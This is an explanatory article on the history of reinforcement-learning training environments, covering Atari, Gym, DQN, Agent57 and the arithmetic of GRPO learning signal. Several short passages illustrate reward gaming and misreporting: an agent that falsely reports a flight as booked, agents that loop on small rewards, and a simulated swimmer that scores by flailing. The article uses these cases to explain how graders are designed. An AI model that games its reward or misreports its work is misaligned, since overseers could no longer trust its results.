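# When Training Environments Were the Bottleneck for Reinforcement Learning: Atari, Gym, Universe, Simulated Robots, Go and Dota

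## What a training environment is, and when it is the bottleneck

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and an algorithm adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The environment is what the program practises in. Environments have included an emulated Atari console, a Go board, a simulated robot hand, a commercial video game and, most recently, copies of office software and code repositories in which language models work as agents. Several times since 2012, researchers have concluded that a lack of suitable environments was holding learning back. The proposed remedies are to build more environments, to simulate them with a learned model, or to let the learning system set its own tasks. Whether environments were the bottleneck in a given case depends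 on what an environment has to supply and what else might have been missing.

### The loop

Suppose a maze has twenty forks in a row, each with a left and a right branch. One branch leads onward, and the other leads to a dead end, which ends the attempt. The exit lies past the last fork.

The learner is the agent. Its exact position in this maze is the state, and what it can see from there, such as a stretch of corridor and some marks on the wall, is the observation. Turning left or right is an action. The environment receives the action, moves the agent, and returns the next observation and a reward, which here is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run from the entrance to the exit or a dead end, after which the environment resets and the agent starts again.

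The agent chooses its turns using a policy, a rule that gives each action a probability based on what the agent has observed so far. In modern systems the policy is a neural network. A rollout is one attempt by the policy from start to finish. The learning algorithm collects rollouts, changes the network's weights to make the turns that led to the exit more probable, and repeats with the new policy. It aims to maximise the expected value of the return, the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … of the rewards in an episode, where the discount factor γ (at most 1) makes later rewards count for less.

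On a chess board, the observation and the state are the same. Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), treats it as a simplifying assumption that they are the same. The assumption fails for a maze seen from inside and for most software seen through a screen, so the policy has to use the history of observations.

### Environment, task and grader

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the environment from the task, which much of the literature merges. The environment consists of the possible states, the available actions and the rules by which one state follows another. A task adds a goal, defined by a reward, a starting state and a point at which the attempt ends. In the paper's example, the same maze can be used for finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding traps. The grader decides the reward. If the task is to find the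 exit, the grader checks whether the agent has reached it. For a coding agent, the grader is usually a suite of tests, and for written work it may be another language model with a scoring guide.

Practitioners do not keep to these definitions. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts environments for others to train on, uses "environment" for a package of tasks, scoring rules and the program that connects the model to them. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, point out that coding environments often contain a single task each, while one imitation spreadsheet program may support hundreds. A count of environments therefore means little unless the reader knows what was counted as one. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, find the same confusion in research papers, where "environment scaling" can mean recording more attempts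 at old tasks, writing new tasks under old rules, or building worlds with new rules. They reserve the term for new rules, and only where the agent could notice the difference. They treat two programs that return the same observations and rewards for the same actions as one environment for training purposes.

### What an environment has to supply

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, specified that an environment must be resettable, efficient and rewardable (reproduced in Willison, 2025). These criteria cover practice on one task, but not the range of tasks or their resemblance to real work. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers both in its survey of how builders judge quality, under the headings of correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity. Li, Jin and colleagues consider only correctness well studied.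 Together, the two lists come to four requirements.

An environment has to generate experience quickly and cheaply, and let every attempt begin from the same starting point. If an attempt takes one minute, a million attempts take nearly two years in one copy of the environment and about seventeen hours in a thousand copies. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, uses this requirement to explain why models learned to operate websites more slowly than they learned to code, although success is easy to check in both. A thousand agents can each have an identical copy of a code repository, but they can't all rehearse the same purchase on Amazon's live site because Amazon would block them. This explanation is plausible, but the essay also identifies other differences. Models see less visual material before reinforcement learning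 starts, and video fills their working memory faster.

The reward has to reflect whether the agent did the task. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, gives the example of a chess agent that is rewarded for capturing pieces and may learn to capture them while losing the game. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked. The grader should check that the reservation is in the database. Graders also sometimes fail good work, for instance when a test requires a file to be in a location that the instructions never mentioned. Rewarding an agent only for winning has a drawback, though, because the reward comes late and a beginner almost never gets it. Researchers call such a reward sparse.

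Training also requires a large, varied supply of tasks of the right difficulty. An agent that practises in one maze can memorise its twenty turns. If marks on the wall show the right branch, reading them becomes the better strategy only when the agent practises in many mazes.

Finally, the environment has to resemble the place where people will use the skill. A robot that learned to grasp a cup under one level of friction may drop it under another. Similarly, a researcher at an AI lab complained to Barber and Denain that many of the imitation websites on offer are buggy and useless for training. This requirement conflicts with the first, because builders have to copy a live website to be able to reset it, and the copy is only as faithful as their budget allows.

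### The arithmetic of learning signal

One can calculate the right difficulty for a task. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for language models, has the policy attempt the same task n times and scores each attempt against the others. In Li and colleagues' description, an attempt with reward r receives the advantage (r − m)/s, where m is the group's mean reward and s is its standard deviation, with a tiny constant added to s to avoid division by zero. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If success earns 1, failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each failure roughly −0.58.

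If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The rewards then provide no evidence that one approach to the task is better than another, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

Let p be the chance that any one attempt succeeds, and treat the attempts as independent. All n succeed with probability pⁿ and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the outcomes differ is therefore

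1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For n = 64 and p = 0.02, the chance that all 64 attempts fail is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%, and the chance that all 64 succeed is negligible. So about 73% of groups are useful, meaning they contain both successes and failures. For p = 0.000001, only about 0.006% of groups are useful, or about one in 15,600.

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of 8 with differing outcomes | Groups of 64 with differing outcomes |
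|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 0.006% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.98 | 15% | 73% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A task's difficulty does not need to be tuned precisely. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) shows that with eight attempts per group, at least half of all groups are informative for any success rate p between about 0.08 and 0.92. Larger groups widen this range but require more computation. The formula fits practice fairly well, since several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

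An agent that always succeeds at a task already has the skill and has nothing more to learn from that task. If it always fails, it lacks the skill and the algorithm has no successful attempts to learn from, which is why *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats groups of attempts that all fail as the central problem. A zero pass rate can also mean that the task is broken, and Anthropic's guide warns that this is usually the case with the strongest models.

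Tasks also become easier for the policy as it trains. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that as training succeeds, most groups become almost always correct and learning slows. A fixed set of tasks that was ample at the start can therefore end up with too few useful ones. Some builders want a mix of tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, so that the impossible ones come within reach as the policy improves.

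The p in the formula applies to a single task. If a model always solves half the tasks in a collection and never solves the other half, the average pass rate is 50%, but the collection yields no signal. The weights can still change when the advantage is zero, because GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, as *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes. That penalty carries no information about the task.

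The zero comes from comparing attempts only with each other. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with a fixed reference, so every failure counts as −1 whatever the rest of the group did. When every attempt in a group fails, the update then pushes the policy away from those attempts, which on average raises the chance of a later success. But the push is proportional to how strongly p responds to small changes in the weights, and that response will normally be tiny when the chance of success is one in a million.

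It is harder to show that barren groups hold models back than to work through the algebra. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance across training checkpoints. But a better model fails fewer problems anyway, so the correlation would appear even if barren groups did not hold models back.

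### Rival constraints, and a test

An untrained agent in the maze turns at random at each of the twenty forks. It reaches the exit with probability (½)²⁰, about one in a million, so its learning curve is flat. A better environment would help. It could start the agent one fork from the exit, where the agent succeeds half the time, and move the start back as the agent improves. An ordering of tasks like this is called a curriculum.

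Three other changes would also work, with the maze left as it is. More compute would allow more attempts, and a few million of them will contain a few successes. A better algorithm could help far more. If it recorded each dead end and never repeated a wrong turn, it would reach the exit within twenty-one attempts. The agent could also start with prior knowledge. If it could already read the marks on the wall well enough to choose correctly at 82% of the forks, it would get through about 2% of the time, which is a success rate that builders of language-model tasks aim for. Some researchers now think prior knowledge was what OpenAI's Universe project lacked in 2016.

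A flat curve therefore doesn't show what caused it. Environments are the bottleneck if more or better environments would have raised performance with compute, algorithm and prior knowledge held fixed. Performance has to be measured on unfamiliar tasks of the kind people care about. Otherwise any simplification of the training environment would count as a better environment, because scores inside it would go up.

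Some recent experiments come close to this test. *EnvHarness* (2026) held the model, the number of environments and the procedure fixed, and compared ordinary software-repair environments with versions altered to target the agent's weak points. With the altered versions, all four models scored 2.7 to 3.7 points higher on a standard benchmark of real software bugs. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) made existing environments harder and trained models on attempts recorded in them. Those models beat others trained on attempts from the original environments in all nine comparisons. Neither experiment used reinforcement learning itself. The first stored written skills for the agent to look up, and the second trained models by imitation. The results are therefore good evidence that environment quality matters when the model stays the same, but weaker evidence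 of how much it matters inside the loop described above. Nobody ran such a comparison for the older projects, so the best substitute is to look at what had changed when work on a stalled problem began to succeed.

Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute the major recent gains in capability to more computing power for reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain answer, in effect, that computing power is largely wasted without good tasks to use it on. Both can be true, since more than one constraint can bind at once. Dwarkesh Patel's essay raises a deeper doubt by suggesting that current models need so many replayable simulators only because they learn so little from each attempt. On that view, the shortage of environments is partly a symptom of poor algorithms, and a more efficient learner would remove much of it. The test still works for a particular method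 at a particular time, but its result can change when the method does.

The question matters now because the companies building the most capable AI models have made this kind of training central. In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quoted, Karpathy called reinforcement learning on automatically checkable rewards the major new stage in how these companies make language models. Patel's essay describes them as betting that millions of checkable tasks across thousands of environments will produce general problem-solving skill. Barber and Denain, after interviewing people who build and buy these tasks, call creating them "a key bottleneck", and Zhang and colleagues likewise see the constraint moving from model capacity to the supply of experience. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a 2026 research blog, reports that the typical agent benchmark has only a few dozen to a few hundred hand-written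 tasks, which is enough to measure a model but far too few to train one.

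## Atari games and the Arcade Learning Environment

Before 2012, reinforcement learning researchers mostly tested their algorithms on small problems that they or their colleagues had written. In Mountain Car, for example, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In Acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum has to swing itself upright. Both appeared regularly in the Reinforcement Learning Competition, which ran from 2004 to 2009 and also used Tetris and a clone of Super Mario.

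*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) argued that a handful of such problems could not show whether an algorithm was generally capable. Researchers can tune an algorithm until it does well on a few familiar problems, and the published score doesn't show how much expert effort the next problem would take. The home-made problems also made perception easy. The competition's Mario gave the agent a description of the objects around it instead of a picture. Versions of Pong written for research often reduced the game to five or six numbers and ended within 1,000 steps. A game of Pong on the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, can easily last 10,000 steps, and predicting exactly where the paddle will go requires knowing the last 18 actions.

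Bellemare and colleagues wanted test problems that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent situations an agent might face in practice, and made by an independent party to keep out the experimenter's bias. Atari games met all three criteria. Commercial developers had written more than 500, from shooters to puzzles, to challenge human players.

### How the environment works

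The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software built around Stella, an open-source Atari 2600 emulator. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, and its game cartridges hold 2 to 4 kilobytes. On each frame, the agent receives the screen, which is 160 by 210 pixels in up to 128 colours, and sends back one of 18 actions. These are the nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed.

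The ALE also tracks the player's score and detects when the game ends. The reward is usually the change in score since the previous frame. Adding a game requires a short piece of code that defines the reward and when the game ends. The game then runs through the same interface as all the others.

A program can save the complete state of the emulator and restore it later, so it can try an action, look at the result and go back. The emulator produces up to 6,000 frames a second, compared with 60 on the real console. The agents that followed were slower than the emulator. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) let their agent choose an action only on every fourth frame in most games, because running the emulator took much less computation than choosing an action.

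The ALE therefore offered speed, exact resets, automatic rewards and varied tasks. Agents were tested on the same emulated games they trained on, so there was no gap between simulation and reality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the ALE as a bridge between toy grid worlds and real robots, complex enough to test perception and delayed reward but light enough on computation to run for millions of steps.

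### The first benchmarks

Bellemare and colleagues used five games to choose the algorithm's design and settings, such as the learning rate, before testing: Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They then drew 50 others at random from 123 suitable games and used them only for testing. The agents still learned every test game from scratch.

The learning agents used SARSA(λ), an established algorithm, to estimate the value of each action as a weighted sum of features. The researchers designed five sets of features by hand. One recorded which colours appeared in which part of the screen, another tried to detect objects, and a third used the console's memory directly. Each agent practised for 5,000 episodes of at most 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play, and then played 500 more for evaluation.

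In 40 of the 55 games, learning agents beat simple baselines such as acting at random or always choosing the same action. In Tennis, the best policy was to do nothing, since a player who doesn't serve can't lose a point. Testing on separate games also revealed a weakness in the object-detecting agent, which did reasonably well on the games used for tuning but fell sharply in performance on the unseen ones.

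Search did far better than learning. Before each move, a search agent used the emulator to try out sequences of actions, then picked the most promising one. At least one of the two search methods beat every learner and baseline in 49 of the 55 games. In Asterix the better one, UCT, averaged 290,700 points against 987 for the best learner. It needed about 15 seconds per move, so a five-minute game of 3,600 moves would take 15 hours. The comparison was uneven because search had a perfect simulator of the consequences of its actions and the learners did not. But it showed that scores hundreds of times higher than those of the 2012 learners were possible. Search did not come first in six games, and four of those (Freeway, Private Eye, Montezuma's Revenge and Venture) had sparse rewards that lay further ahead than it searched.

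### DQN

A year later, Mnih and colleagues, at the company DeepMind, replaced the hand-designed features with a neural network that learned from the pixels. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, takes in four recent frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels in grey, and outputs one number for each action. That number, Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Correct estimates satisfy, on average,

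Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Training computes the right-hand side with the network's current estimates and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the two sides.

Successive frames of a game look almost alike, and training on them in order can destabilise a network. DQN therefore stores its last million frames of experience and learns from random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. To use the same settings for every game, Mnih and colleagues also counted each positive reward as 1 and each negative reward as −1. The only setting they changed between games was how often the agent looked at the screen. It looked at every fourth frame, except in Space Invaders, where it looked at every third because the lasers blinked at a rate that made them invisible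 at every fourth.

DQN trained for 10 million frames on each of seven games. The table gives average scores, except for the human figure, which is an expert's median score after about two hours of play.

| Game | Random play | Best earlier linear learner | DQN (2013) | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
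| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the expert at Breakout, Enduro and Pong. It scored far below the expert on the last three games in the table, which Mnih and colleagues attributed to those games needing long-term strategies.

DeepMind published a larger version in *Nature* in 2015. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that it outperformed earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of 49 games. In more than half the games, it scored above 75% on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. It trained on 200 million frames per game, which became the standard for later work. That is about 38 days of play at normal speed, though the emulator alone would need only nine hours at 6,000 frames a second.

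### Above the human score in every game

Average scores rose quickly after 2015, but they hid failures on individual games. By 2019 the strongest agents beat the human score in 51 or 52 of the standard 57 games. One of them, MuZero, reached 27,469% of the human level at Beam Rider but did no better than random play at Venture.

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first learning agent to pass the human baseline in all 57 games. The games where earlier agents had fallen short were hard for different reasons. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of actions before it sees any positive reward. In Skiing, each missed gate adds five seconds to the agent's time, but the agent learns that time only at the bottom of the slope and has to work out which of its many earlier moves made it slower.

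Agent57 trains a family of 32 policies within one system. Policy j learns from the reward

rⱼ = rᵉ + βⱼ rⁱ,

where rᵉ comes from the game, rⁱ is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and βⱼ sets how much the bonus counts. Each policy also has its own discount factor, between 0.99 and 0.9999. The difference is large over a long game. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 90% of its value at 0.9999, and less than a hundredth of one per cent at 0.99. A controller tracks which policies have recently scored well and uses those more often, so that the agent can explore in one game and plan far ahead in another.

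The agent passed the human score in 51 games within its first 5 billion frames. The last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play. Two years later, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) reworked the algorithm in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, and the new agent passed the human score in all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play.

An agent could pass the human baseline and still play imperfectly. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues note that the baseline may understate what people can do and that, in some games, all the agents of the time scored far below the best possible score.

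### The lapse of the split, and memorised games

The designers of the ALE wanted researchers to fix an algorithm's settings before running it once on the test games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that researchers had applied this rule inconsistently. Some chose their settings using the whole collection of games, and some tuned them separately for each game. Three of the seven games in the first DQN paper were among those the designers had originally set aside for tuning.

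Several pressures probably worked against the rule. Every agent trained on the test games anyway, so the split applied only to the choice of settings, and a table of scores doesn't show when researchers chose them. Rerunning old methods on dozens of games took a lot of computing, which encouraged researchers to compare their results with published numbers. Once most games were easy, researchers became more interested in the ones where agents still failed. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues measured their design changes on a "challenging set" of ten games, eight of them outside the original tuning set. This is a sensible way to fix known weaknesses, but games that guide a design can no longer test whether it generalises.

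A weaker form of the practice continues. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) reports choosing one setting on two games, Alien and Amidar, and then using it on all 26 games of a benchmark that includes those two.

The choice of games and settings can affect which algorithm looks better. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, compared DQN with a successor called Rainbow and found that their ranking could change with the subset of games. Castro also found that scores depend heavily on whether an episode ends when the player loses one life or only when the game is over. The libraries most researchers now use to access the ALE, including the successor to OpenAI's Gym, have different defaults for this setting.

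The games were also flawed as tests because the original console had no source of randomness. In almost all of them, the same actions from the start always produce the same result, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately crude algorithm called the Brute, which stores the histories it has tried in a tree and replays the best one, occasionally departing from it at random in search of something better. The Brute never learns to interpret the screen, yet in an earlier evaluation it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

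Machado and colleagues' remedy was sticky actions, which give the emulator a 0.25 probability on each frame of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. A memorised sequence with twenty changes of action then runs exactly on time with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. An agent that watches the screen can correct for the delay. The researchers trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions.

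| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute's scores collapsed and DQN's hardly changed, which is good evidence that DQN was responding to the images on the screen. Earlier remedies had been weaker. Mnih and colleagues began each episode of the 2015 version with up to 30 idle actions, but the game was still deterministic after that, and methods like the Brute still did well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones would prevent memorisation, but it can also make a careful agent walk off a ledge. With sticky actions, an agent near a ledge can release the joystick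 early and will most likely stop in time.

Sticky actions leave a game's levels unchanged, so they don't test whether an agent could handle a level it had never played. Procgen, a later set of games with generated levels, measured that kind of overfitting. Machado and colleagues did add some variety to the ALE by giving agents access to the console's switches for game mode and difficulty, which turned existing games into dozens of closely related ones with almost no extra work.

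### Constraint or yardstick

The Atari games were decades old when the ALE appeared, and the emulator already existed. Researchers had lacked a common way to connect an agent to many games, and a reward they did not have to design. Earlier groups had studied Pitfall!, Frogger or Pong one at a time, using restricted versions or their own simulators and object detectors. The ALE mostly integrated existing parts. Commercial games needed scores, so their developers had in effect already written the reward functions.

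The game score was free and good enough to train on, but it had defects as a reward. Machado and colleagues point out that in some games an agent can collect small rewards in a loop and ignore what a human player would consider the point of the game. Clipping rewards made it practical to use the same settings in every game, but it also means that an agent cannot tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000.

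After 2012, a shortage of games did not limit the agents. Researchers normally trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a DQN network trained on one game could not play another well. Adding a fifty-eighth game would not have taught Agent57 to play Skiing. Performance rose from slightly above random to above human while the games stayed the same, and the 200-fold reduction in the experience needed between Agent57 and its successor came from changes to the algorithm.

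More training alone was not enough. Machado and colleagues found that doubling DQN's training from 100 to 200 million frames produced a statistically significant improvement in only 18 of 60 games, though five runs per game may have been too few to detect some real gains. The first linear learners trained on Pong for 5,000 episodes, probably tens of millions of frames, and still lost almost every point. Computing power mattered more for the hardest games, where Agent57 needed billions of frames. Prior knowledge could also substitute for a better learning algorithm. By 2016, researchers had hand-designed features that let a linear learner match DQN in several games.

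It is harder to tell whether the ALE removed a constraint on the field as a whole. DQN followed it within about a year, and without the ALE, testing whether one algorithm could learn many games from pixels would have taken much more work. But Q-learning and experience replay were about twenty years old by then, and the recent ingredient was the deep image-recognition network. Mnih and colleagues cropped their images to a square because they were using graphics-processor code from the 2012 system that had transformed image recognition. Because the environment and the missing part of the algorithm arrived at almost the same time, we can't tell from the history how far either would have advanced the field alone. Most plausibly, the ALE met a real need with little effort and then served mainly as a benchmark, since further progress came from better learning on the same games.

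### What is still hard

Castro reports that researchers generally feel the ALE is "saturated" because further gains have become hard to find. Much of the remaining work limits how much an agent can practice. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play per game. Even under this limit, some agents now exceed the human level on average. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) describes an agent that learns partly inside its own model of the game, and reports a mean score of 157% of the human level and a median of 71%. Five comparable agents have means of 125 to 146% and medians of 37 to 67%. Because their medians are below 100%, all six agents score below the human level on at least half the games.

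For Private Eye, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) lists a human score of 69,571 and a random score of about 27, and none of its four learning agents averages more than 100. Kapturowski and colleagues had warned that such a small budget gives researchers an incentive to work on games where exploration is easy, and doubted that an agent could learn some of the others from scratch in that time. The comparison with humans is also uneven because, as Kumaran and Hassabis observed of Breakout, people start the game already knowing how a ball bounces off a wall.

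Better exploration does help when agents have more practice. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) built an agent called Wayfarer that invents its own intermediate skills. It learns features of the game that change slowly as it plays, which tend to distinguish regions that are hard to travel between. For each feature u, it trains one skill with the reward u(later) − u(now) and another with the opposite reward, so the two skills together move the agent back and forth between regions. These rewards are available even when the score doesn't change. On the same ten challenging games, Wayfarer has the best results of any agent that learns from a single copy of the game, with the largest gains in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

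General models that bring prior knowledge to Atari games have not replaced specialised training. *AtariBench* (2026) compared vision-language models with reinforcement-learning agents trained separately on each game. The specialised agents ranked first in 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible. Because they had practised the games on which they were tested, the result is better evidence of the value of that practice than of which kind of system learns a new game faster.

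Another line of work removes the conveniences that made the ALE so productive. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's company. A camera watches a small screen, and a robot with three motors moves an ordinary Atari joystick. In place of a console, the ALE runs on a cheap single-board computer, and markers beside the picture signal the reward. The game keeps running while the agent chooses an action. About 165 milliseconds pass between an image appearing and the joystick responding, not counting the time the network needs to choose.

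The agents learned all six games the researchers tried, in runs of five and a half hours. The experiments took about 145 hours in total and needed no human intervention. An agent receives about 600,000 camera frames per run. At that rate, one robot would need more than a month per game to collect as much experience as DQN was originally trained on. Collecting experience in parallel requires building more robots, and each complete set-up costs a little under $1,000.

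Javed and colleagues then moved the trained policies to a second robot built to the same design. Scores fell in all six games. In Pong, the agent moved the paddle in the right direction but narrowly missed the ball, because the second joystick responded with slightly different timing. In two games the researchers let the agent keep learning on the new robot, and its performance improved.

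## OpenAI Gym and the common interface

The Arcade Learning Environment gave researchers one way to connect an agent to many games, but only Atari games. Simulated robots, board games and textbook problems came with their own software, so anyone who wanted to try an algorithm on all of them had to connect it to each separately. Connecting ten algorithms to fifty environments this way could take 500 pieces of code, while a shared interface reduces that to 60, one for each algorithm and one for each environment.

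OpenAI released Gym in 2016 to supply a common interface. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung et al., 2016) describes it as an attempt to combine the best parts of earlier benchmark collections in the most convenient package possible. The first release contained small control problems, sequence tasks such as adding long numbers, the Atari games, Go on two board sizes, and robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine. Much of this already existed elsewhere. A public website had a scoreboard for each environment.

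### What the interface hides

In CartPole, one of the small control problems, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. One attempt takes a few lines of Python:

```
env = gym.make("CartPole-v0")
observation = env.reset()
done = False
while not done:
    action = choose(observation)
    observation, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
```

`reset` starts a new episode and returns the first observation, four numbers that give the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The function `choose` stands for the policy, which is trained outside these lines. `step` carries out the chosen push, advances the physics by one tick, and returns the next observation, a reward of 1 if the pole is still up, a flag for the end of the episode, and diagnostic information.

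If the first line names an Atari game, the observation becomes a picture and the action a joystick move, but the rest of the loop stays the same. The algorithm never deals with the emulator or the code that reads the score. In the Go environments, an existing program, Pachi, plays the opponent's moves inside `step`, so Go becomes a one-player problem for the learner.

Environments that share the interface can still differ in the form of their observations and actions. DQN has one output per action, which works for a choice between two pushes but not for a robot joint that accepts any force within a range. The basic loop also doesn't include a function for saving a state and returning to it, which the search agents on Atari had relied on.

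### The design decisions

Gym defined an interface for environments but not for agents, because Brockman and colleagues wanted to allow for different styles of learner. Some update after every step, while others collect a batch of experience first. They also gave every environment a version number. If CartPole's behaviour changed, CartPole-v0 would become CartPole-v1, so that scores under the same name always referred to the same task. By default, Gym logged every step and reset, which was enough to draw a learning curve.

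"OpenAI Gym" recommended reporting how fast an agent learned as well as its final performance, because anyone can raise a final score by using more computation. One suggested measure of learning speed was the number of episodes an agent needs to reach a threshold, such as 90% of the best achievable score.

The scoreboards took some inspiration from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, but Gym had no hidden test set because running every entrant's code on unseen environments would have cost too much. Brockman and colleagues instead asked entrants for a write-up with code, so that other researchers could reproduce the result and judge whether the algorithm had merely been tuned to the task. This depended on those researchers choosing to check.

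Gym spread quickly. By October 2022, people had installed it more than 43 million times and over 32,000 projects on GitHub used it, according to the Farama Foundation (2022), the non-profit that now maintains its successor. Programmers wrote libraries of algorithms for the interface, so someone with a new environment could try several algorithms without implementing them.

But as with the Atari games, a bigger collection didn't make any one agent more capable, because agents still learned each task from scratch. Brockman and colleagues listed training across a sequence of tasks as future work. Gym also gave researchers little reason to build rich environments, because these are expensive and a paper that introduces one has no earlier results to compare with, unlike a paper on a standard task. Researchers did share new environments through the interface, and OpenAI reused it for the far more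 ambitious Universe. But eight years later, *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a built-in collection that still consists of toy problems, classic control, simple two-dimensional physics and eleven MuJoCo tasks.

### Fragile results on the common tasks

A few of the MuJoCo tasks became a standard test for new algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) examined how far researchers could trust the results. They ran four popular algorithms on four Gym tasks, five times each, with different random seeds, which determine things like the network's initial weights. The table gives the average scores.

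| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,888 | 1,255 | 3,043 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,965 | 2,715 |
| Walker2d | 1,582 | 2,285 | 3,072 | 2,926 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 214 | 107 |

DDPG is the best of the four methods on HalfCheetah, where a two-legged figure has to run, and the worst on the other three tasks. A researcher who reported only HalfCheetah could make DDPG look like the best method.

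Scores also varied widely within a single algorithm. Henderson and colleagues compared three published implementations of TRPO with the same settings. The implementations scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah, but the one that scored 205 was the best of the three on Hopper. Enlarging PPO's policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300 lowered its HalfCheetah score from 2,201 to −1,180.

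They also ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test of the difference gave p = 0.0016. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and a few will look very different by chance, so the p-value calls for some caution. The result still matters in practice because many papers of the time averaged five runs or fewer, and some reported only the best of several.

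An agent could also get a respectable score while failing at the task. In Swimmer, an agent can score about 130 by curling up and flailing, and its learning curve looks like successful training. Henderson and colleagues therefore recommended showing videos of the behaviour, running more seeds, testing for significance and reporting all settings.

Gym's version numbers kept the tasks fixed, and the variation came from the agents, which Gym deliberately left unspecified. More environments would not have removed that variation, although testing on a wider range of them makes it harder to pick one that favors a particular agent.

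### From Gym to Gymnasium

OpenAI put few resources into Gym after the release, and by late 2020 nobody was maintaining it. In early 2021 the company handed control to the developers of PettingZoo, a similar library for environments with several agents. They found that Gym often failed to install correctly. In October 2022 the group became the Farama Foundation and released Gymnasium, a continuation of Gym that most projects could adopt by changing one line of code.

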